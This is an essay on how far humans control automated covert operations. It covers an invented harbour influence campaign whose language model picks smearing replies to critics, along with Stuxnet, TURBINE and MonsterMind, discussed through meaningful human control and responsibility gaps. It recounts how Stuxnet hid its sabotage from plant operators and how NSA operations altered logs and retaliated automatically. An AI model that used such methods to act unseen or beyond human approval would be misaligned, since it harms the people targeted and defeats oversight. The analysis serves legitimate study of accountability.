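# Human supervision of automated covert operations that choose from pre-written scripts

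## Where human decisions enter a scripted operation

A covert operation is one whose sponsor intends to stay hidden, or at least to be able to deny involvement. Networks of fake social-media accounts, secret computer intrusions and acts of sabotage can all qualify. United States law defines "covert action" more narrowly, and that definition affects who must authorise one. In some covert operations, software carries out much of the activity using scripts, which are actions or sequences of actions that people wrote in advance. A set of scripts is called a playbook.

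A trigger is the condition that makes the software start a script, such as a date or a word in somebody's post. Selection is choosing, at the moment of action, which script to run and against whom. A person who does this work by hand makes that choice every time. When software makes it, people have made most of their decisions earlier and in general terms, such as what kind of reply each kind of post should get. It can then be hard to say whether anybody decided on the particular act that did the harm.

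### One reply, from writing to posting

In an invented example, a government wants a neighbouring country to lease a harbour to one of the government's own state companies, and it wants to keep its campaign secret. Its contractor sets up a network of persona accounts, which are social-media accounts run under an invented or borrowed identity. The accounts answer local people who post about the harbour, using software that has five stored replies. One praises the jobs the lease would bring, one asks a critic for sources, one changes the subject to fishing quotas, one is a friendly joke, and one accuses the critic of taking money from a rival bidder.

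People make several decisions before a scripted operation publishes its first post. An official decides that the campaign should exist and what it is for. A copywriter drafts the accusation, knowing the subject but not the person who will receive it. A manager approves the five replies, and could strike one out. Someone sets the target and the trigger, in this case public posts that mention the harbour. An engineer decides how the software will select among the replies, and someone switches the network on. At each of these steps, a person could refuse or ask for a change.

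Then a school nurse writes that the lease will close the public beach. Her post meets the trigger, and the software selects the accusation and an account to post it from. If the contractor has built in an approval point, a step at which the operation waits until a person says yes or no, the nurse's post and the proposed reply are shown to an operator, the person who runs or supervises the system during the operation. Without an approval point, the reply goes out in seconds. Someone can still delete it, pause the network, or remove the accusation from the playbook, but by then the nurse's neighbours may have read that she takes bribes.

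Nobody in this story wrote "accuse the nurse". The copywriter wrote an accusation with no addressee, and the engineer wrote a procedure for finding addressees. Six questions help to locate the deciding in an operation like this:

1. Who wrote the script?
2. Who set the target and the trigger?
3. Who or what chose the action?
4. Who could stop it, and how fast?
5. What record did the operation leave?
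6. Who answered for the result?

In the harbour campaign, people wrote the script and set the trigger, and software chose the action unless an operator had to approve it. How quickly anyone could have stopped it depends on whether somebody was on shift that evening. A log of only the posted text will show that the accusation went to the nurse, but not what selected it or whether a person saw it first. The person who answered for the result may well not be the person who should have.

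### What an operator can predict

The engineer's method of selecting scripts greatly affects what anyone can know beforehand. Fixed rules might say that if a post contains "beach", the system runs the accusation, and if it contains "jobs", the system runs the praise. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) describes automation by fixed rules as deterministic, meaning that the same input leads to the same output. An operator can therefore use the rules to work out which reply any given post will receive. She can also spot problems in advance, such as a post that says "the lease will pay to clean up our beach", which would draw the accusation too. She cannot foresee everything that people will post, and Liu and Xu point out that such a system has to rely on human judgement when circumstances fall outside its preset rules.

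The engineer could instead have a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, read each post and choose the reply. He would write an instruction such as "pick the reply most likely to weaken the objection". The model may well handle the cheerful beach post better than a list of words would, but there would be no list that a person could read to see how replies are chosen.

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, drew this contrast long before today's language models. Programs built on explicit rules store information as symbols that people can inspect and correct. Neural networks, which include language models, store it in the strengths of their internal connections, so people can only feed them test cases and observe the output. The operator might run a thousand old posts through the model and find that it picks the accusation for, say, 4% of them. She would then have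 a frequency and a rough idea of which posts draw the accusation, but she still wouldn't know what will happen to the nurse.

As long as the model can only pick among five stored replies, she still knows the worst sentence it can send, because one person wrote each reply and another approved it, but she doesn't know who will receive it. If the model may write its own replies, she can't know the worst sentence in advance either.

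### In the loop and on the loop

People who design and regulate automated systems often describe a human as "in the loop" when the system cannot act until a person approves, and "on the loop" when the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. The harbour campaign's operator is in the loop if there is an approval point before every reply. If she has a live display with a pause button instead, she is on the loop.

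Both phrases describe the system's layout, and neither shows that a person really decides. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, argue that presence in the loop is not enough for control. A person may influence one part of a process but not the parts that matter more morally. She may have too little information, or too few options, to do more than press a button when a light comes on. Even a person whose action makes a real difference may misjudge what the system can do. The operator who sees a post, a proposed reply and two buttons can block one accusation, but she cannot change the trigger that will find the next critic or check whether the nurse takes anyone's money.

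Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, a paper about autonomous weapons, makes a similar point with a fighter pilot. Software sorts the radar data and shows the pilot icons that mark other aircraft as friend or foe. The pilot makes the final decision on whether to fire, but relies on the software's classification to make it. People in this position are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it.

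Suppose, as an illustration not drawn from any real operation, that a network has 1,000 accounts and each requires 20 choices a day. If an operator needs 20 seconds to read the post, read the reply and decide, reviewing all 20,000 choices takes about 111 hours a day, or about 14 people working eight-hour shifts without a break. Two reviewers would see about 14% of the choices. A sponsor with only two reviewers could make the network wait for approval and run at about a seventh of its speed, let it post the other 86% unseen, or have the reviewers try to cover everything at just under three seconds a choice.

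A sponsor who automated the work to save labour has little reason to hire the other twelve people. Matthias remarks in a footnote on automated cancer diagnosis that if every machine could have a human expert to control it, nobody would need the machine. Sparrow expects the same pressure in war, where the reasons for building autonomous weapons are also reasons for letting them choose their targets. The reviewing workload depends on which choices need approval. If only the accusation needs approval, and it comes up in 4% of cases, one person could review the day's 800 choices in about four and a half hours.

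### Tracking and tracing

In 2013, the campaign group Article 36 brought a more demanding phrase, "meaningful human control", into use in a report on British weapons. Liu and Xu recount that by 2014 it had become a central theme of United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. The phrase still has no agreed definition, but it broadly means that the system responds to the relevant human reasons and that a person who understood the system is responsible for its results. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turn that idea into two necessary conditions. They start from a theory of free will by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, which holds that people are responsible for an action when the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own.

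The tracking condition requires a system to be "responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances", and to the facts those reasons depend on. One can test this by asking what the system would have done if the facts had been different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but was actually detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

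Suppose the official behind the harbour campaign wants to accuse only people who are in the rival bidder's pay. The word list picks out "beach", so it would have accused the nurse whether or not she took money, and it fails to track his reasons. If he is instead content to smear any critic, then on this account the same list does track his reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this consequence. They describe a commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it for an unlawful attack anyway. The weapon is under her control, and she is culpable. A covert operation can therefore be entirely deceitful and still be under meaningful human control. The tracking condition rules out operations that no longer follow anyone's reasons.

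The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be in a position to understand both what it can do and what effects it may have, and that others may justly hold those effects against him. He need not be present when the system acts. Responsibility can trace back to an earlier decision, as it does when a drunk driver can no longer control the car but is responsible because he decided to drink.

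In the harbour campaign, the engineer has seen the tests and knows that the model sometimes accuses the wrong people, but regards targeting as the client's business. The official accepts that the campaign is his, but believes the contractor's assurance that only paid critics get the accusation. Tracing requires one person who both understands the system's limits and accepts responsibility for its use, and neither of them does both. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same split between programmers who know a weapon's limits and commanders who overestimate it. If the engineer had shown the official the test results and the official had signed anyway, the reply to the nurse would trace to the official, although he had never heard of her. Adding an approval point staffed by a hurried operator would not achieve this.

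In *Meaningful Human Command*, the military writers Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue that meaningful human control is the wrong goal because it assumes machines with little autonomy and people who micromanage them. They want a commander to set the intent and the limits and leave the execution to others, including machines. They note that the United Nations expert group now speaks of "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Their objection counts against a rule that a person must approve every act. It has less force against tracking and tracing, since Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven explicitly say that a person can be in control from a distance and well ahead of time.

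### Gaps, crumple zones and too many people to ask

A responsibility gap is a harm for which no person can fairly be held responsible, because nobody controlled or foresaw it. Matthias explains that the operator is ordinarily responsible for a machine when it works as its manual specifies, and the manufacturer is responsible when it doesn't work that way, because the operator relies on the manual to predict and control the machine. A machine that changes its own rules while in use disrupts this arrangement. Matthias imagines a lift that learns from the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, at great cost. Nobody, including the manufacturer, could have predicted this.

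Sparrow asks who should stand trial when an autonomous weapon deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. The programmers may have warned the buyers of the weapon's limits, and the more autonomous the weapon is, the less the programmers can predict or control it. The commanding officer did not choose the target. The machine cannot suffer, so nobody can punish it. Sparrow concludes that it would be wrong to send such weapons to war.

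Sparrow's argument for a responsibility gap applies very little to a playbook with fixed rules, because the software follows the list and whoever put it to use is responsible. A language model that picks among stored replies is a harder case, but it need not keep learning in use, and people approved every sentence it can send. Sparrow allows that if a weapon is merely unpredictable, the officer who uses it may be like one who orders long-range artillery fire and accepts that some shells will land off target. An official who approves an accusation and lets a model find the recipients seems to be in much the same position. The argument for a gap gets stronger as the software gains more freedom over what it does and to whom.

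Other philosophers doubt that there is a responsibility gap. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that harms done through AI leave too many responsible people rather than none. On his view, a person must answer for a harm if she helped to cause it and had an obligation to guard against it, even if she was not at fault. His model is a careful lorry driver who, through bad luck, runs over a child. Nobody should punish the driver, but he owes the parents an account of what happened. By that standard, the copywriter, the manager, the engineer and the official all owe the nurse an explanation. Kiener and Sparrow disagree partly because they use "responsible" differently, since Sparrow is asking whom we may punish and Kiener is asking who owes an answer. Kiener grants that having so many responsible people is hard to manage in practice. Here, each of the four can blame the other three. Schulzke,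 in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, replies to Sparrow that the military chain of command can settle who is responsible, but a contractor's network of persona accounts may have no comparable structure.

In practice the blame may land on whoever was closest. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes a person with limited control over an automated system who takes the blame when it fails and so protects the system, as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by taking the force of a crash. One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve had jammed open, and the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water in the steam generator tank. Misled by the readings they did have, the operators shut off pumps that the automatic safety system had started. Less than two weeks later, a front-page headline blamed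 the accident primarily on human error. Elish does not deny that the operators made mistakes, but she objects that the story left out the people who had designed the control room and the managers who had ignored weeks of trouble with the pipes. In the harbour campaign, the obvious candidate for blame is the reviewer, who has three seconds for each choice and whose "yes" is in the log.

### What secrecy adds

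All these accounts assume that somebody will ask who was responsible. Sparrow holds that the relatives of people killed in war are entitled to know who was responsible and why, and Kiener gives the people harmed a right to demand an answer. The nurse thinks a rude stranger from her own town insulted her, so she does not know there is anyone to ask. She may report the stranger's account to the platform, but she cannot complain to a government whose involvement is hidden from her.

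Courts and newspapers rarely see the record of a covert operation. The first press stories about Three Mile Island blamed the operators, but federal studies and a presidential commission then examined the plant, and their findings are a large part of why Elish can give a different account. A covert operation may never be investigated this way, or may be investigated only after a leak that contains part of the file. A sponsor who wants to be able to deny everything also has a reason to keep few records.

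Secrecy also makes tracing harder for people inside the operation. Tracing requires understanding both what the software does and whom it affects, and when few people are allowed to know about an operation, fewer can understand both. The copywriter may not know which government she is writing for, and the engineer may never see the posts that come back. The sponsor can still hold an internal inquiry, but it will be investigating its own decisions, with no outsider to ask why the accusation was in the playbook.

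## Stuxnet: sabotage with every decision made in advance

The contractor in the harbour campaign could have required a person to approve every reply, but the makers of Stuxnet did not have that option. Stuxnet was a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer, built to damage the centrifuges at Natanz, where Iran enriches uranium. The machines that controlled the centrifuges were cut off from the internet, so the makers could not watch the damage happen, approve it or stop it. The *Stuxnet Dossier*, a February 2011 technical study by the antivirus company Symantec, gives this isolation as the reason the program carried everything it needed for the sabotage.

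A centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas in a fast, fragile rotor. Natanz ran its centrifuges in groups of 164, using industrial controllers made by Siemens. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013), a study by a specialist in the security of such controllers, describes two attacks on the centrifuges. The older one raised the gas pressure inside them. Somebody submitted a copy of its code to a public virus-checking service in 2007, but no antivirus company understood what it was. The newer attack, from 2009, changed the speed of the rotors.

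Gupta recounts in *How Stuxnet changed cyber warfare* that Sergey Ulasen, a Belarusian malware expert, identified the worm in June 2010, and that the journalist Brian Krebs brought it to wider notice on 15 July. Five days later, Symantec began monitoring traffic between infected computers and the servers the worm's makers used to track and update it. On 16 September, Langner and his team published their conclusion that the target was Iran's nuclear programme. Langner says nobody wanted to believe this for months.

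### The choices inside the program

Stuxnet copied itself to many computers, but it tampered with a controller only if the attached equipment matched a configuration its makers had specified. At a cement plant, for example, it could infect the office computers but would not tamper with the kiln controllers.

The makers also chose when the damage would happen. The older attack waited for a combination of conditions inside the plant that Langner says might occur very rarely. The newer attack ran roughly once a month. *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran* (D'Ascanio, 2015), a Red Cross teaching case, reprints a December 2010 analysis by the Institute for Science and International Security that describes the cycle. The program ran the rotors too fast for 15 minutes and then waited about 27 days. Then it slowed them drastically and brought them back to speed, which took 50 minutes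 or more. After another 27 days, the cycle started again.

The attackers also set a limit on the damage. During the older attack, the program monitored the centrifuges so that it could stop before hundreds of them broke at once. Langner argues that this limit was meant to hide the sabotage, because a mass failure would have led Iranian engineers to the cause, whereas rotors that wore out early would make them doubt their own equipment. While this attack ran, the program also replayed recordings of normal readings to the control room, so the plant's operators, the only people close enough to stop it, saw nothing wrong.

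Stuxnet's makers set loose limits on its spread. Symantec found that a copy on a USB stick deleted itself after infecting three computers, and that the program would infect no new computers after 24 June 2012.

All of these were fixed rules. An engineer who had the code and a description of the plant could work out what Stuxnet would do to a given controller, though not which computers it would pass through to reach it. Langner concludes from the complexity of the attacks that Stuxnet's makers must have tested them on working centrifuges filled with real uranium gas.

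### Approval in the White House

*Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran* (Sanger, 2012), a *New York Times* article adapted from Sanger's book, attributes Stuxnet to the United States and Israel. By Sanger's account, President George W. Bush authorised the operation, code-named Olympic Games, when he saw few other ways to slow Iran's nuclear programme. The Americans first planted a program that mapped the plant's controls and reported back to the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service. The agency and an Israeli military unit then wrote the worm, and American laboratories tested it on centrifuges of the same design as the plant's, some of which Libya had surrendered. Near the end of Bush's term, his officials laid the wreckage of a centrifuge from these tests on a table in the White House Situation Room.

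Barack Obama kept the programme going. Sanger reports that Obama received an update and authorised the next step every few weeks, and certainly after a major attack. Olympic Games therefore had an approval point between stages of the campaign. On the Institute's 27-day cycle, a controller infected in the summer of 2009 could have gone through seven or eight attacks, without anyone choosing them individually, before March 2010, when the makers compiled the next version known to Symantec.

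In the summer of 2010, after the worm had turned up around the world, Obama asked his advisers, "Should we shut this thing down?" They told him it was unclear how much the Iranians knew about the code, and that it was still doing damage. He decided to continue. Langner argues that shutting it down was no longer possible, because the attackers "simply lacked the technical capability to call the attack off". Obama could have refused to send new versions, but his staff could not remove the old ones from the controllers.

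The sourcing for this account is respectable but limited. Sanger interviewed current and former American, European and Israeli officials over 18 months, but none of them let him use their names. A second newspaper report, by Ellen Nakashima and Joby Warrick of *The Washington Post*, also credited American and Israeli experts working under Obama's secret orders; Small Wars Journal's *Stuxnet was Work of U.S. and Israeli Experts* (2012) carried extracts from both. The second report makes American and Israeli authorship more credible, although the reporters may have spoken to some of the same people. The account of a president carefully weighing each step comes largely from people who worked for him, and Langner thought the officials looked eager to take credit. Brecher's *Cyberattacks and the Covert Action Statute*, a law review article, cites Sanger but still says that the source of Stuxnet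 "is not known definitively".

Parts of the story also fit badly with other evidence. Sanger writes that new versions hit Natanz in the weeks after the meeting and that the last of them disabled nearly 1,000 centrifuges. The Institute's analysis puts the loss of about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, at least several months before the meeting. The 3,280 copies of the worm that Symantec had collected by February 2011 all belonged to three versions, the latest compiled in April 2010. Later versions may have existed only inside the plant, where Symantec could not collect them. But if the big loss came before the meeting, it cannot have resulted from Obama's decision to carry on.

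Even the link between Stuxnet and the broken centrifuges is an inference. Iran's centrifuges often failed anyway, and Langner notes that nobody outside knows how many controllers the worm reached. Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, then Iran's president, did say that hostile software had caused problems in "a limited number of our centrifuges".

### How it got out

Officials in Sanger's account described the worm's worldwide spread as an accident. They told Obama that an error in the code had let it jump from the centrifuge controls to an engineer's computer, which later carried it onto the internet. One briefer suspected that the Israelis had modified the worm and added, "we don't know if we were part of that activity." Vice President Joe Biden blamed the Israelis outright.

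Langner says this cannot have happened. An infected controller held only the sabotage code, not the code that copied the worm, so it could not have infected the engineer's computer. He thinks contractors spread the worm by taking infected laptops from Natanz to their other clients, whose own contractors carried it further.

Symantec's evidence supports this kind of route. Every copy of the worm kept a list of the computers it had passed through, and Symantec used these lists to trace 12,000 infections back to ten initial infections at five organisations, all with a presence in Iran. Gupta describes the first victims as five companies that supplied parts to Natanz. If so, the worm started outside the plant and had to spread to get in. By late September 2010 it had infected about 100,000 computers, about 60% of them in Iran, and Symantec had seen internet addresses from more than 155 countries.

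McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues found in *Stuxnet 0.5* that an earlier version, in circulation by November 2007, spread only through infected project files for Siemens's engineering software. The makers gave the 2009 version several more ways to spread, and Langner suggests they may have done so because they had lost direct access to the people who worked on the controllers. Infected computers with an internet connection sent their names and addresses back to the makers' servers. Langner takes this as a sign that the makers expected the worm to reach bystanders and accepted that it would. Symantec says only that they may have considered these infections necessary.

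The bystanders' losses were real, though modest compared with a broken centrifuge. Somebody had put a hidden program on their computers. Microsoft had to patch the flaws that the worm exploited, and Symantec worked with computer emergency teams to warn the owners.

### The case for control in advance

Stuxnet is probably the best example for anyone who thinks people can exercise all their control in advance. On physical damage, it does well on Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition, because its makers wanted to break centrifuges at Natanz and the program left other machinery alone. Neither Symantec nor Langner reports that it broke equipment anywhere else. That alone would be weak evidence, since the makers disguised the damage as ordinary wear and a breakdown elsewhere might have gone unexplained. The code is better evidence, because the analysts could read the conditions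 that had to be met before it would cause damage.

Narrow conditions also tend to fail safely. Iran later changed the number of centrifuges in each group, and Langner says changes like this would have made the older attack useless. The risk was that the attack would do nothing, which would have harmed hardly anyone but its makers. In the harbour campaign, by contrast, the word list leads to a false accusation against a school nurse because she mentioned a beach.

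In April 2026, two researchers at the security company SentinelOne disclosed fast16, a program that is apparently older than Stuxnet and has a similarly narrow condition. It falsifies the results of engineering simulations and was probably written in 2005. The Hacker News' *Pre-Stuxnet Fast16 Malware Tampered with Nuclear Weapons Simulations* (2026) reports Symantec's finding that it interfered only when the simulated material passed a density that uranium reaches only in an imploding weapon. Schneier (2026), in *Fast16 Malware*, considers it probably American and says it was deployed against Iran, but a Slovenian news article, *Tajno orožje za napad na Iran, o katerem niso smeli govoriti* (2026), says there is no evidence that anybody used it for sabotage. Fast16 can therefore show that its designers planned sabotage around a narrow condition, but not that the method worked.

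This kind of control requires very detailed knowledge of the target. The makers of Stuxnet could write a narrow condition because they had mapped one plant and, if Sanger is right, had centrifuges of the same design to practise on. Nobody can know in the same detail who will criticise a harbour lease in the future.

### What the conditions left out

Stuxnet's makers allowed it to tamper with only one plant's controllers but to copy itself to almost any Windows computer it met. The second decision led to the 100,000 infected computers. People made that decision too, so the spread does not refute the idea of advance control. It does show that a narrow trigger for the most harmful act can leave the rest of an operation with few limits.

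A more serious difficulty is that the reasons for an attack can change. Although Stuxnet could check whether it had reached the right equipment, it had no way to check whether its sponsors still wanted that equipment broken. Suppose Iran had agreed in 2011 to stop enriching uranium in return for a promise of no further sabotage. The controllers already infected would have continued the attack. The cutoff date in June 2012 stopped new infections, but Langner found nothing in the program that could disable the malicious code on a controller. The makers could send updates through infected computers with internet access until Iran's telecommunications provider blocked the connection to their servers in August 2010. The makers cannot recall the code either. *How the mighty have fallen* (Amir, 2026) reports that a reconstruction of its source code is now on GitHub, a public site for sharing software.

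Margulies (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities Below and Above the Use of Force Threshold*, argues that when software acts without specific human approval beforehand, states should take precautions both before and after it acts. They should study the target network, use other systems to monitor the software, review how it performs, and help to repair unintended damage where they can. If Sanger's account is right, the makers of Stuxnet studied their target thoroughly. Repair was also technically easy. Langner says Iran's engineers needed only to reload their controllers from clean computers, and that someone could have told them so in a friendly phone call. However, a government that made that call would have been admitting to the sabotage.

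Secrecy also makes it hard to establish who answered for the result. Tracing requires a person who is informed and answerable, and in Sanger's telling, Obama comes closer to being that person after the summer of 2010 than before it. At the meeting, his briefers could not say who had changed the code or whether Americans had taken part. Afterwards he knew that the worm had spread, and he chose to go on. The public record of that choice, however, is a newspaper article with no named witnesses. The worm kept a better record of where it had been, but that record did not include the names of the people who sent it.

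A human saboteur can also hide his employer, so the silence of governments is an objection to covert operations in general more than to automation. WTOP News' *America 250* (2026) reported in July 2026 that no government had yet openly claimed responsibility for Stuxnet. But some people at Natanz lost their jobs over the failures, according to one of Sanger's unnamed officials, who said "we soon discovered they fired people." The attackers had hoped the Iranians would blame bad parts or incompetence.

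## TURBINE and MonsterMind: the NSA's automation of intrusion and response

The makers of Stuxnet decided everything in advance because they could not reach the controllers inside Natanz. In its wider hacking work, the National Security Agency (NSA) could keep sending commands to the programs it had hidden on foreign computers, but it did not have enough people to do so.

In 2013, Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, gave journalists classified NSA documents describing TURBINE, a system for controlling hidden programs in bulk. In a 2014 interview, he described another system, MonsterMind, which he said would strike back at foreign cyberattacks without human approval. The evidence for MonsterMind is Snowden's account rather than NSA documents.

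### Too many implants for the drivers

The NSA hides programs, which it calls implants, in the computers it hacks. Some copy files or record through the computer's microphone, and others block websites or corrupt downloads. The Intercept (2014), which revealed the details of TURBINE that March, reports that the agency had only 100 to 150 implants in 2004. Tailored Access Operations, the agency's hacking unit, raised the number to tens of thousands over the next six to eight years.

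In a presentation that The Intercept dates to August 2009, NSA staff named scale as one of their greatest challenges. They wrote that human "drivers" limited how much hacking the agency could do, and tended to "operate within their own environment" without considering the bigger picture. The first complaint is about a shortage of labour, as with the reviewers in the harbour campaign. The second is bolder, because it implies that software with a view of every implant will choose better than a person who looks after a few. TURBINE would control implants "by groups instead of individually", so the network could grow to millions of implants.

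One leaked page, which The Intercept also published, describes an "Expert System" that picks the tools each implant should have and applies the rules for using them. It passes its decisions to other modules, which carry them out on the appropriate implants. Computerworld interpreted this as selection by preset rules, with little or no human input. The page may be slightly later than The Intercept thought, since an online archive's entry for the NSA's *Intelligent command and control* (2014) gives its creation date as 2010.

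If Computerworld is right, TURBINE was as predictable as the harbour campaign's word list to anyone who had the rules. But the NSA did not expect users to study the rules. Its Technology Directorate wrote in 2009 that TURBINE would "relieve the user from needing to know/care about the details". A user could ask for everything about an application without knowing where the target's computer stored that information.

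This is an ordinary thing to want from software, but it makes Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition harder to meet, because the person requesting the data no longer needs to understand how the software gets it.

### Who picked the targets

People apparently still decided whom to hack. The NSA identified its targets by "selectors", such as email addresses, that mark a person's internet traffic. When sensors detected a selector, they could alert TURBINE, which tried to infect the computer within a fraction of a second. That was too fast for anyone to approve each attempt, so the last human decision about a particular person probably came when someone added the selector to the list of targets.

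Matt Blaze, a cryptography expert at the University of Pennsylvania, asked how anyone could know that the system was targeting only the people the NSA wanted. Even if it was, he added, "how is it controlled?" If a selector belonged to the wrong person, the software would treat that person like any other target.

Accurate selectors would not protect innocent people either. On an internal message board, an NSA employee described hacking the system administrators of foreign phone and internet companies to reach other people through their networks. "Sys admins are a means to an end," the employee wrote. Software that infects such an administrator can still meet Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition, because the people who use it intend to infect the administrator.

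### More implants than anyone could use

*Computer Network Operations GENIE*, a secret budget request for 2013 from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, helps to explain why the NSA wanted automation. The GENIE project paid for the agency's break-ins to computers and network equipment. The request does not mention TURBINE, but one of its aims for the year is "automated and on-demand" operations, so that people would have to carry out fewer by hand. The digital-rights group EFF dates the document's release to 17 January 2015, ten months after The Intercept's story.

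The table sets the request's targets for 2013 beside figures for 2011 from The Daily Dot's *Introducing Genie, the NSA's $652 million botnet*.

| | 2011 | 2013 (target) |
|---|---|---|
| Compromised machines | 68,975 | 85,000–96,000 |
| Machines the NSA tried to access (2011) or had in active use (2013) | 8,448 | 9,000–10,000 |
| Active machines cited in intelligence reports | no figure | 750–800 |

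In 2011, the NSA tried to use about one in eight of the machines it had broken into. For 2013, it planned to have roughly one in ten in active use and expected fewer than one in a hundred to be cited in a report.

The request covers 1,870 civilian and military posts. As a rough illustration, if a million implants each needed one minute of a person's attention a day, the NSA would need about 2,080 people working eight-hour shifts, more than the whole project employed. The shortage of drivers had therefore limited the hacking, although nobody had intended it to. Removing that limit makes others more important, such as rules on who may be targeted. The request cut one of two civilian posts in a small part of the project whose duties included "ensuring legal and policy adherence". The agency may well have had other people doing that work, so the cut is only weak evidence of its priorities.

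Mikko Hypponen, a malware expert at the Finnish company F-Secure, told The Intercept that governments could arguably justify a small number of infections aimed at adversaries, but that millions of automated infections would be "out of control". He also warned that an implant may open a computer to other attackers, in which case it can harm the computer's owner even if the NSA never uses it.

### The NSA's reply

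The NSA responded a day after the story appeared. Its *Statement in Response to Press Allegations* (2014) says reports that the agency had infected millions of computers are inaccurate and reports of indiscriminate hacking are "simply false". It also says the agency's operations must be lawful and "as tailored as feasible", and that the NSA does not impersonate the websites of American companies. The statement does not mention TURBINE or automation.

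Two days later, The Intercept pointed out that it had never said the NSA had reached millions, only that the agency had built a system meant to allow it. Earlier reports had put the number at 85,000 to 100,000. The Intercept also quoted an April 2011 document in which the NSA described pretending to be a Facebook server to infect a target's computer. The agency declined to tell The Intercept what legal and operational setting the implant system worked in.

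The denial about numbers is therefore compatible with nearly everything in the documents. But the documents also have limits. Much of their content is planning, and people proposing a system tend to describe it at its best. The Intercept reports that TURBINE had been running "in some capacity" since at least July 2010, and that some of a $67.6 million budget item for 2013 was for expanding it. Neither fact is evidence of how many choices the Expert System made in practice, or how often a person checked them.

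Stopping TURBINE should have been easier than stopping Stuxnet, because the NSA could still send instructions to its implants. The agency could also set one type of implant to delete itself after a fixed time. But somebody first had to notice a mistake, and the victims would have found that hard. According to the GENIE request, the project's operations hid their intrusions by altering the logs on the machines they entered. Unless the victim kept a separate record, only the NSA would have a full account of an error.

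Mark Zuckerberg, the founder of Facebook, learned through a leak that the NSA had apparently posed as his company, and he had enough access to President Obama to complain to him by telephone. The people whose computers the agency infected may still not know that their machines were compromised.

### MonsterMind and the wrong hospital

Snowden described MonsterMind to James Bamford, an author who specialises in the NSA, for an August 2014 *Wired* article, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *NSA planned automated cyberwarfare program*. He said the software would constantly watch for traffic patterns that indicated a known or suspected attack, and could then retaliate without human involvement. The *Wired* article described the programme as "in the works".

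All of this depends on Snowden's account. He had worked for the agency, and The Moscow Times' *Snowden* (2014) reports that MonsterMind was what finally led him to leak, so he presumably believed what he said. But he also had a reason to present the system at its worst, and as a contractor he may have seen a plan without learning what became of it. The NSA declined to discuss the details, and its spokeswoman said that Snowden should come home and talk to the Justice Department. The agency has never confirmed that it deployed the system.

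Later sources add little. In 2020, Margulies still wrote only that the NSA was "allegedly" working on automatic-response software, citing a source from 2015. The GENIE request shows that the agency used its break-ins to detect foreign cyber operations and help defend military networks. This makes the detection half of MonsterMind more believable, but it is not evidence of automatic retaliation.

Snowden's main objection was that the software could hit the wrong party, because attackers often route their traffic through other countries. Somebody in China could make an attack look as if it came from Russia, he said, "and then we end up shooting back at a Russian hospital."

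In that case the software might correctly identify the computer that sent the traffic but would be wrong about who was using that computer, which the traffic alone may not show. A subcommittee of the US House of Representatives concluded in 2010 that tracing could help locate the origin of an attack afterwards, but that tracing every interaction was impractical and probably unconstitutional. Snowden objected to MonsterMind on similar grounds, because the NSA would first need secret access to virtually all private communications entering the United States from abroad.

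Suppose, for illustration, that such a system sends 200 automatic replies a year. If it identifies the attacker correctly 95% of the time, it will strike ten wrong parties a year. At 99.5%, it will strike one, which could still be a hospital.

This calculation treats the errors as accidents, but an attacker can cause them deliberately. Someone who knows that the United States retaliates automatically, and wants it to quarrel with Russia, has a good reason to send his attack through a Russian computer. He would then be choosing the target, even though the NSA's engineers had written the script and set the trigger. A success rate measured on earlier attackers would not apply to him.

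Adding a person does not solve this by itself. An operator who sees only what the software sees, and has to respond immediately, may well strike the same ten parties. She needs time to check other intelligence, or to consider why a hospital would be attacking the Pentagon. Supporters of automatic replies say she lacks that time because, as Margulies points out, a delay of seconds can determine how much damage an intrusion does.

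### Blocking instead of striking back

A supporter of automation could reply that software can act quickly without retaliating, by blocking the hostile traffic or taking only steps that people can undo.

Blocking largely avoids the attribution problem, because the software has to recognise an attack but not identify who is behind it. If the hospital's computer is sending harmful traffic, blocking it makes sense whoever is in control. The hospital might lose its connection to some American networks for an hour, which could be a serious nuisance, but somebody can restore the connection when the hospital complains. An unfair block is also much less likely to start a war than an unfair counterattack.

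Reversible action inside somebody else's computer is harder to defend, because it still depends on picking the right computer and knowing in advance that the action is reversible. Snowden told *Wired* that in 2012 the NSA tried to break into a major internet router in Syria and disabled it by mistake, temporarily crippling internet access there. That story also rests on his word. If it is true, the agency misjudged the effect of an operation meant only to give it access.

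The reply therefore works well for automatic defence, but it does not justify MonsterMind as Snowden described it, because he objected to the automatic strike. Margulies, who favours giving states some latitude to use autonomous software in response to attacks, holds that even a state acting in lawful self-defence would use force unlawfully if the effects spread to a third state's networks. He also writes that countermeasures should aim to persuade the responsible state to meet its obligations. A strike on a hospital uninvolved in the attack would be very unlikely to achieve that.

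### Routine choices and dangerous ones

TURBINE took people out of routine choices, such as which tool to put on which computer. A bad choice might expose one person's files, and the main worry is how many such choices the system could make. MonsterMind, if it existed as described, would have taken people out of a much rarer choice that could start a conflict. A legislature might then learn of the hostilities only after they had begun. *Will Cyber Autonomy Undercut Democratic Accountability?* raises this danger about autonomous cyber systems in general.

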